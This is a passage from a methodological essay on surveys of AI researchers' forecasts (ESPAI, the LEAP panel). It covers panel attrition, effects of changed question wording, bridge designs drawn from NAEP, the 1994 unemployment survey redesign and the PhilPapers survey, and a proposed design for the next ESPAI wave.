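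| | Panel | Fresh sample |
|---|---|---|
| People contacted | 352 | 2,652 |
| Replied | 84 (24%) | 524 (20%) |
| Usable forecasts of HLMI | 49 | 289 |
| 50% date in 2016 | 2062 | 2058 (all 2016 respondents) |
| 50% date in 2019 | 2076 | 2060 |

The published date for ESPAI's 2016 wave is 2061, but the organisers of the 2019 survey got another date, 2058, when they reprocessed the 2016 answers in the same way as their own. They took the median shape and median scale of the respondents' gamma curves instead of averaging the curves.

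Over a little more than three years, the field's forecast date for HLMI barely changed, while the panel's moved 14 years later. One would expect a year or two of that shift from a forecaster who had learned only that HLMI hadn't arrived yet. Neither change was statistically significant.

For the panel, that says very little. If a 95% interval centred on a 14-year delay includes zero, it must also stretch to a delay of at least 28 years. The answers are therefore compatible with no change at all and with a delay of nearly three decades. (This is a loose translation, because the significance tests compared whole probability curves up to 2080 instead of the 50% dates.)

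The panel is evidence against a large move towards earlier dates. Based on the spread of answers in later ESPAI waves, a sample of 49 people would give a margin of error of about 13 years either way if their two answers were unrelated, and a smaller one if they were related. The true margin may be wider, because the panel's 14-year shift towards later dates wasn't significant. But even a margin of 20 years would exclude a shift of more than six years towards earlier dates. A shift like the 13-year one from 2022 to 2023 therefore probably didn't happen in this group between 2016 and 2019.

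A panel this small also loses its advantage in precision. With 49 people, it would measure the change as precisely as the two much larger cross-sections only if people's answers in 2016 and 2019 were correlated at about 0.8.

Chance could easily explain why the panel and the fresh sample moved by different amounts. Another possibility is that people already in the field in 2016 had become more sceptical, while newcomers forecast earlier dates and kept the overall figure steady. Comparing a panel with a fresh sample can reveal that pattern, but here the two groups were also forecasting different events. The easier definition alone could have kept the fresh sample's date early.

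The organisers also changed the questions about narrow tasks. In 2016 respondents predicted when a task would be feasible, but in 2019 they predicted when someone would have achieved it and made it public. This stricter condition should push dates later, but in the fresh sample the dates for 13 of 18 tasks moved earlier, by 25 years for writing a bestseller and 29 years for the Putnam contest. *Forecasting AI Progress* treats such a shift as certain evidence that beliefs had changed. It is good evidence against a wording effect, but the fresh sample consisted of different people and provided only about 37 forecasts per task.

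### LEAP and its one repeated question

LEAP is much larger than the 2019 panel, and its members answer far more often. The Forecasting Research Institute set out to recruit prominent people whom policymakers might consult. Its launch announcement describes a plan for monthly surveys over three years, with 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Alongside them are 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Fewer than a quarter of the experts are computer scientists, so LEAP's results aren't a continuation of ESPAI's.

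Most waves cover a new subject. Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from Wave 1 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). The question asks how much AI will have affected human society by 2040, on a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for ranking technologies. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("century"), agriculture is at level 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans is at level 10 ("epoch"). Respondents give each level a probability, and their expected level is the average level, weighted by those probabilities.

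Of the experts and superforecasters, 264 answered both times. The table gives the mean expected level for each group, with the public for comparison.

| Group | Wave 1, summer 2025 | Wave 8, spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The experts' average expected level rose by about 0.2, as if each expert had moved a fifth of their probability up by one level. This change is modest but probably real. The institute reports that 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than one level and 11% lowered it by as much. If the changes roughly follow a bell curve, those shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels. With some 200 experts in the comparison, the standard error is about 0.06, less than a third of the rise.

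Those two percentages also require a panel. A quarter of the participants moved by more than a full level in nine months, split fairly evenly between up and down. Two samples of different people would have shown a small net rise, as if everyone had moved up slightly.

The institute also reports the level that each person considered most likely. The share of matched experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, which looks like a much bigger change than the mean's shift of a fifth of a level. I trust the mean more, because someone who gives level 7 a 34% chance and level 8 a 33% chance would change their answer by moving a single percentage point from one to the other.

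Because the question names 2040, the passing of time can't have produced the rise. By Wave 8, AI had nine months less to have an effect, so with no other news, respondents should have lowered their estimates a little.

The repeated question isn't about timelines, despite the title of the institute's post. A person could come to expect more from AI by 2040 without changing their date for HLMI. The Wave 8 questions about dates were new. In one, panelists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then gave a date for that agreement, assuming it happens. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a date of 2050.

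A single wave cannot show whether 2050 is earlier or later than these people would have said in 2025. ESPAI's 2047 cannot serve as the baseline, because LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows the system to cost up to five times as much as a human. The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. An expert who holds all the median views gives an 80% chance of that happening and, if it does, a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. That expert's overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), in about 2057.

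Wave 8 also had new questions about the length of software task that AI can complete with 80% reliability, as measured by the evaluator METR. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed just over three hours. So even within this one wave, people who answered in the last few days could have known about a result that earlier respondents didn't.

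By July, two more waves had followed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers Wave 9, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10. Neither reports a repeated question.

### When a share of votes became a probability

One LEAP result from 2025 could have misled anyone comparing waves. In Wave 1, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. The survey asked them "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each one at that time as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the white paper that the institute released on 10 November, reported this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of the rapid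 scenario.

Bouchard objected that a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. Similarly, someone who thinks 30% of panelists will choose "slow" should answer 30% whether they are 99% sure or only 51% sure.

Connacher Murphy had defended the presentation in reply to Bouchard's earlier criticisms. Murphy explained that nobody can settle objectively whether progress was "rapid", so the institute asked people to predict their colleagues' verdict because it could score and reward those predictions. But Murphy agreed that the report should explain this more clearly. By 2 December the institute had changed the text to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Bouchard credits titotal, another writer on the forum, with persuading the institute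 to make the change. The institute made the same correction to its forum post, *Introducing LEAP*.

How much does the distinction matter? For a respondent who thinks about it carefully, with *P* as their probability of rapid progress:

*expected share = P × share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid + (1 − P) × share choosing it if progress isn't*

If the respondent expects the panel to be unanimous, the expected share equals *P*, and the original wording was harmless. But people already disagree about what AI can do. Murphy mentions that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario, while others in the discussion found that absurd. A respondent might expect 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 10% to choose it if it isn't. Their answer would then be 13.5% if their *P* is 5%, and 52% if it is 60%.

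In that example, the respondent's belief rises by 55 points but the answer rises by only 38.5, so if the institute repeats the question, the results could understate a change of opinion. A reader could make a larger error by comparing the "23% chance" from 2025 with a later question that does ask for a probability. Copies of the first white paper and the launch announcement still carry the uncorrected figure.

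The new AGI question also depends on what panelists will say, but it doesn't have this problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

### Drop-out, practice and age

LEAP's monthly surveys are due to end in 2028, so asking what panelists will say in 2030 assumes that they can still be surveyed then. Panels lose members after recruitment, which survey researchers call attrition, and the loss starts early. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports 277 expert respondents, or 82% of the 339 on the panel. The share was 88% for economists and 75% for people in industry. By Wave 8, the 264 people who had answered both times were about two-thirds of the experts and superforecasters at launch.

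The uneven turnout between professions probably matters little in LEAP. The institute compared the groups' forecasts in pairs and found significant differences in 7.8% of cases, compared with about 5% expected by chance. If economists and industry staff make similar forecasts, losing more of one group than the other hardly changes the result.

Attrition was a bigger concern in the 2019 panel. Only 14% of those who answered again had first degrees from Asia, compared with 29% of those who didn't answer again. People with first degrees from Asia tend to expect HLMI sooner, which may explain why the panel's 2016 forecast was 2062, while the forecast for all 2016 respondents was 2058. This difference doesn't by itself bias the measured change, because the panel compares the same people in both years. The measured change would be biased if the people who dropped out changed their minds by a different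 amount, but we can't check this without their second answers.

Repeated questioning may also change people's minds. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote explanations of their forecasts. At that rate, a member who completed all eight waves would have spent nearly six hours thinking about the future of AI. Most researchers have no reason to do that, so the member's views might drift away from those of colleagues who were never invited. The public's expected level rose by only 0.07, so repeated questioning doesn't seem to push everyone's answers upwards. It could still affect experts, who have more relevant knowledge to draw on when they think about the questions.

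A panel becomes less representative of a growing field over time, even with no drop-outs or practice effects. Everyone in the 2019 panel had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015. By 2022 the pool of authors at those conferences was about five times as large, so even with all its members, the panel would have represented a small and increasingly senior part of the field.

### Refilling a panel brings the old problem back

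A shrinking, ageing panel can be replenished by recruiting new members. Comparing the average of all members in each wave then reintroduces the composition effect, because the membership has changed between waves.

Engelberg and colleagues found this in the survey of economists. Between 1992 and 2006, an average of 34 people answered each quarter. Over a typical year, about nine of them dropped out and ten others joined, so about 25 answered at both the start and the end. In February 2008 the Philadelphia Fed announced that its forecasters now expected growth of 0.7% in the current quarter, down from 2.2% three months before. It didn't mention that six people had answered only the earlier survey and eight only the later one. At the extreme, the six might all have been optimists and the eight all pessimists.

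A survey's average can change because one person doesn't reply, even if nobody changes their mind. If four forecasters expect inflation of 4%, 4%, 2% and 2%, the average is 3%. If someone who said 2% misses the next survey and the others repeat their answers, the average rises to 3.3%. If someone who said 4% misses it instead, the average falls to 2.7%. A missing reply could also hide a real change in the opposite direction.

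In the actual data, changes in membership made almost no difference to the median inflation forecast, but they did affect how uncertain the economists appeared to be. In both 1998–99 and 2001–02, economists who answered both surveys became more certain about inflation, while the full group of respondents appeared to become less certain. A likely reason is that differences in confidence between forecasters last longer than differences in their forecasts. After four years, the correlation between people's ranks was 0.44 for uncertainty and only 0.13 for expected inflation, so replacing a confident person with a cautious one has a lasting effect on the uncertainty the survey measures.

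Engelberg and colleagues recommend following individual forecasters. They draw an arrow for each economist from the old forecast to the new one. Around the attacks of September 2001, nearly all the arrows point towards lower growth, but some economists had become more certain and others less. A chart of averages would have shown that expected growth fell, but not that almost every economist had lowered their forecast.

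For readers who want a single number, they suggest comparing only people who answered both surveys, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with its 264 repeat respondents. LEAP could go further, because some of its members' forecasts can now be checked against events. In Wave 2, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave at least 81%, and another quarter gave no more than 30%. AI-assisted work has since solved two of the problems, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams reported in November 2026, so that question can no longer be used to measure changes in opinion. But the institute knows who gave which answer, and could check whether the experts who gave the lowest probabilities have revised their other forecasts the most.

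Comparing only the people who answered every time works well for two waves but badly for a long series. In 2004 the Philadelphia Fed's staff considered creating an experimental panel of economists who had answered every survey since the start of 1999, but found there were none.

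## How can a series change its questions and stay comparable?

Questions, like panels, can become outdated. For example, ESPAI's task about famous open problems still refers to some that are no longer open. If the organisers keep the wording, respondents have to guess what the question means, but if the organisers correct it, nobody can tell how much of the next shift in answers comes from the correction.

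People who run school tests have known about this problem for decades. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of American schoolchildren since 1969, asked the same science question about acid rain in four rounds between 1978 and 1988. Kolen reports in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that pupils' answers improved, presumably because acid rain was in the news and not because they had learned more science.

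### Asking both versions in one wave

A bridge design lets organisers change a question and still compare its results with earlier waves. In the year of the change, they draw one sample and give a random half the old version and the other half the new one. Analysts can compare answers to the old version directly with the previous wave. The gap between the two halves measures the effect of the new wording. Later waves can use the new version alone, and analysts subtract the gap from the results to make them comparable with answers to the old version.

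Write *A* for the average answer to the old version and *B* for the average answer to the new one, with a number for the wave. The change comes in wave 2:

*change from wave 1 to wave 2 = A₂ − A₁*

*link: L = B₂ − A₂*

*change from wave 1 to wave 3 = (B₃ − L) − A₁*

In this invented example, respondents give the probability of HLMI by 2050.

| Wave | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | |
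| 2 | 36% | 44% |
| 3 | | 47% |

The average rose by 6 points between the first two waves, from 30% to 36%. Subtracting the 8-point link from the 47% in wave 3 gives 39% on the old question, a total rise of 9 points since wave 1. Without this adjustment for the change of wording, the rise would appear to be 17 points.

Splitting wave 2 in half makes its averages less precise. If 900 people answer in each wave and their probabilities have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of a full wave has a standard error of 30 ÷ √900 = 1 point. Each half of wave 2 has only 450 people, so its standard error is √2 times as large, or about 1.4 points.

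The link is a difference between two halves, so its standard error is √(1.4² + 1.4²) = 2 points. The comparison of wave 3 with wave 1 includes that error as well as the errors of the two full waves:

√(1² + 1² + 2²) ≈ 2.4

The 95% margin is therefore 4.8 points either way, compared with 2.8 if the question had never changed. An error in the link also affects every later comparison with wave 1. If chance made the wave 2 link 3 points too large, waves 3, 4 and 5 will all look 3 points too low beside wave 1, and larger samples in those waves won't correct this. Comparisons among the later waves aren't affected, because they all use the new version.

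### When the link fails

Subtracting the same 8 points in every later wave assumes that the wording effect stays the same, but it may change. For example, if the new version leaves out physical work, that could change the answers a lot while robots are clumsy and only a little once they improve. If the wording effect had shrunk from 8 points to 3 by wave 3, the 47% would correspond to 44% on the old question, and the rise since wave 1 would be 14 points instead of 9.

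When forecasts are in years, a single bridge wave is also not enough to tell whether the new wording shortens them by a fixed number of years or by a fixed proportion. Suppose the old version gives 30 years and the new one gives 20 in the bridge wave, and the new version gives 10 in the next wave. The old version would now give 20 years if the new wording subtracts ten years, but 15 if it cuts forecasts by a third.

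The only real check is to repeat the split in a later wave, as Kolen says of a proposed link between two versions of NAEP. Repeating it also provides new answers to the old question, so that wave can be compared with earlier ones without the link. But it is a fairly weak test of whether the wording effect has changed. In the example, the difference between two links has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so a change from 8 points to 3 could easily go unnoticed.

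### The reading scores of 1986

NAEP learned the value of a bridge after running its 1986 assessment without an adequate one. The results showed steep falls in reading since 1984 among 9- and 17-year-olds, but a slight improvement among 13-year-olds. In *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988), NAEP's director, Archie Lapointe, said that if the falls were real, "the whole world would have recognized that we have a reading problem". State officials and publishers of other tests had seen nothing similar, and NAEP held the results back.

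NAEP's staff then worked through the possible causes, including the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger on a day when some pupils sat the test. In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control. They could not rule out NAEP's changes to the assessment itself, or estimate the effect of those changes from the data they had.

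A panel appointed by the Education Department came closer to identifying a cause. Most of its members blamed the test's design and administration, according to *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988). Pupils had taken the test 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had answered more background questions. The panel also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. One member, the reading specialist Jeanne Chall, disagreed and argued that the falls were real and due partly to schools moving away from phonics.

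The existing data couldn't settle this, so in 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 test and the 1986 test to samples of pupils. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990), in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment*, used these experiments to separate the change in pupils from the change in the test. According to Rothman's (1990) summary of their conclusions, in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, reading had declined slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. Most of the apparent collapse probably came from putting the 1984 questions in a different context. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure."

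So Chall was right that scores had declined, but the decline was small. The recovery by 1988 also counts against the 1984 scores having been a fluke. Even so, the report called the results "not fully understood", and officials again declined to publish the 1986 scores. A slightly faulty link would also produce a small dip and recovery at every age. If the new booklets had lowered scores a little more in 1986 than in 1988, correcting with the 1988 figure would leave some of the false decline in place.

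The 13-year-olds' results showed a slight rise before the correction but a slight fall after it, so the new booklets had apparently raised their scores while lowering those of the other two age groups. A single link for all pupils would have been wrong for every age group.

This case should worry anyone who relies on matched questions, because many of the questions were the same in both years. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, attributes part of the fall to changes in the order and context of the questions. Mazzeo and von Davier, in *Review of the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) Test Design*, write that analysts can rarely predict such context effects but can sometimes find them afterwards if they have the right data. NAEP now assumes that any change might matter, so it repeats whole blocks of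 questions intact instead of reusing single questions.

NAEP also has two separate assessments. The main one can follow changes in what schools teach, while the long-term one has kept its old booklets and procedures. Running both costs more, and their results don't always agree. In writing, for instance, the main assessment showed larger gains among high-school pupils than the long-term one did. Even the long-term assessment has had to change, though. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for the tests, notes that an update to that assessment's procedures disrupted the trend lines in 2004.

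### Unemployment in 1994

In January 1994 the US government changed both the questionnaire and the method of interviewing in the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey of about 60,000 households that produces the unemployment rate. Before the change, from July 1992 to December 1993, a separate sample of about 12,000 households answered the new version while the main survey continued with the old one, so that the results could be compared.

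In 1993 the new questionnaire gave an unemployment rate 0.45 percentage points higher than the old one, a difference the Bureau of Labor Statistics rounded to half a point. In a labour force of about 130 million, roughly 600,000 more people would have been counted as unemployed because the questionnaire changed. Estimates from January 1994 also used population figures from the 1990 census instead of the 1980 census, so the published series changed for two reasons in the same month.

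Polivka and Miller (1998) re-estimated the effect in *The CPS after the Redesign* and found that the redesign had changed the overall unemployment rate by much less than the half point the first comparison had suggested.

The test ran for eighteen months but could still mislead, because the two versions went to two separate samples, not to random halves of one. If the parallel sample would have shown higher unemployment under either questionnaire, that difference would have looked like an effect of the questionnaire. The first comparison measured *W* + *S*, where *W* is the effect of the new method and *S* is the effect of being in the parallel sample.

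Polivka and Miller explain that a second phase of the parallel survey makes it possible to separate the two effects. After the main survey had switched to the new version, the parallel sample got the old one. In this phase, subtracting the old version's result from the new version's gives *W* − *S*. Averaging the differences from the two phases gives *W*, as long as neither effect changed in between. With invented values of 0.1 for *W* and 0.35 for *S*, the difference would be 0.45 in the first phase and −0.25 in the second, and the average would be 0.1.

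A survey of AI researchers can avoid most of this trouble because its organisers already have a single list of email addresses and can randomly assign versions within it. *S* should then differ from zero only by chance.

### What philosophers believed in 2009 and 2020

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers changed both the population and the questions of their PhilPapers survey without a bridge between the old version and the new. The first survey, in 2009, collected answers to 30 questions from 931 philosophers at 99 leading departments. For the second, in 2020, they invited 7,685 philosophers around the world and offered up to 100 questions. They kept the wording of the original 30 but made it easier to endorse more than one answer.

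In "Philosophers on Philosophy: The 2020 PhilPapers Survey", Bourget and Chalmers warn readers not to compare the survey's main results with those from 2009. For the comparison over time, they used only the 30 questions that both surveys asked and only philosophers at 100 departments, chosen by much the same criteria as in 2009. That left 648 of the 1,785 people who had completed the 2020 survey. They counted an answer only if the respondent endorsed a single option, and put people who skipped a question under "other", as in 2009.

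The restriction matters because the wider sample differed, for example in having a higher share of theists. Comparing everyone in 2020 with the 2009 departments would therefore have made philosophers in 2020 look more religious than a like-for-like comparison does.

Changes to the answer options were harder to handle. If people who used to pick one side now endorse both, support for each side alone falls although nobody has changed their mind. Bourget and Chalmers therefore measured how far each answer was above or below the average for its question, and called the change in that figure a swing. If 50% choose one answer and 30% the other, the average is 40%, so the figures are +10 and −10. If every answer then loses the same number of points, the figures stay the same and all the swings are zero.

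This works only if the new format drew people away from both sides evenly. If it drew more from one side, a false swing would appear. Giving a random half of the 2020 respondents the old answer options would have shown whether the loss was uneven.

The remaining changes were modest. The largest swing was 7.5 points, away from the view that the standards for knowing something are the same in every context. Non-classical logic gained 6.7 points on a question with two options, so the gap between them changed by 13.4 points. With samples of this size, a swing on such a question has a standard error of roughly 2 to 2.5 points. The biggest swings are therefore probably real, but the last few in the published top ten, at a little over 3 points, could be due to chance.

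Most of the swings among people who answered both times were under 2 points. These people had moved slightly away from the view that some knowledge doesn't rest on experience, while the other respondents in the comparable departments had moved towards it. Bourget and Chalmers think that younger philosophers who hadn't taken part in 2009 explain much, but not all, of this kind of difference.

### A plan for the next survey of AI researchers

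AI Impacts has already run its 2024 wave, so the first chance to build a bridge into ESPAI is the wave after that. The 1986 reading scores are a reason to bridge the whole questionnaire instead of one question at a time. A random half of the sample would get the 2023 questionnaire unchanged, including the question order, and the other half would get a revised one that keeps the exact wording of many questions.

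| Question | In the revised half | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, FAOL and the four named jobs, in both formats | Same words, including the mistaken 40 years | These carry the main series |
| Extinction from any cause; priority of safety research | Same words | They give the clearest evidence on views of risk |
| Long-run impact of HLMI | Respondents can skip it | Making it compulsory may have lowered the 2023 answers |
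| Solving a famous open problem | Lists only problems that are still unsolved | Some of the old examples are no longer open |
| Tasks with notes on the state of research in 2016 | Drops the notes | They are out of date |
| Tasks that AI may already have achieved | Adds an "already feasible" box | Respondents can't easily say so now |

Suppose half the respondents get the old questionnaire and half get a new one. If the two halves give similar answers to a question worded the same way in both, analysts can pool the answers and lose no precision. If the answers differ, the surrounding questions have affected them, and analysts should compare only the half with the old questionnaire to the 2023 results.

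Judging by the spread of earlier answers, a new wave as large as the last one could measure a change in the typical HLMI forecast to within about 3 years either way in the fixed-probabilities format, or about 4 years with only half the respondents. That loss of precision is small compared with the last reported shift, which was 13 years. The check for agreement between the halves is less precise, with a margin of four or five years, so analysts should publish the results from both halves even when they pool them.

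The narrow tasks need more care because each had about 250 answers in 2023, and splitting those between two versions and two formats would leave about 60 in each group. The organisers could assign the few reworded tasks to more people and accept fewer answers on the others. They should keep choosing at random who sees which task, because people who pick a question may answer it differently from people assigned it. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 43% of all those who saw an optional question about immortality said they would choose immortality, compared with 37% of those assigned the question.

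A bridge can also be run after the change, as NAEP's was. Nobody measured the effect of changing ESPAI's question order between 2022 and 2023, but the organisers could still give the 2022 questionnaire to a random group. If that group gave an "extremely bad" outcome higher probabilities than people given the 2023 version, the change in order would help explain why concern seemed to fall between those waves. This would not be proof, because the effect of the order might have changed since then. The organisers could test the effect of payment in the same way, by offering a random group nothing and comparing its forecasts with everyone else's.

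If the organisers widen the survey again, perhaps to company researchers who rarely publish, they will need enough authors from NeurIPS and ICML to continue the series that began in 2016. If these authors make up 30% of the wider population and 2,700 people reply, about 810 replies would come from the two original venues. With the questions shared out as in 2023, about 500 of those respondents would give a usable answer on HLMI, and only 250 of them would have received the old questionnaire.

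Inviting enough of these authors to make up 60% of replies would double those numbers. In estimates for the whole population, each of their replies would then have a weight of 0.5 (30 ÷ 60) and every other reply a weight of 1.75 (70 ÷ 40). The other four venues from 2023 need a smaller reserve of their own, because any comparison with the 2023 headline date has to cover all six venues.

The published results should report the answers to each version separately for the two original venues, the six venues of 2023 and the full sample, using the same analysis procedure for every wave. Readers also need the link for each reworded question with its standard error, both questionnaires in full and in order, and anonymised answers labelled with the version and venue group. After the 1986 episode, NAEP's researchers advised using new questions for long-range trends only once they had appeared in two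 consecutive assessments. If ESPAI's organisers followed that advice and ran both versions for two waves, a chart could show the old and new questions as separate lines that overlap for those waves.
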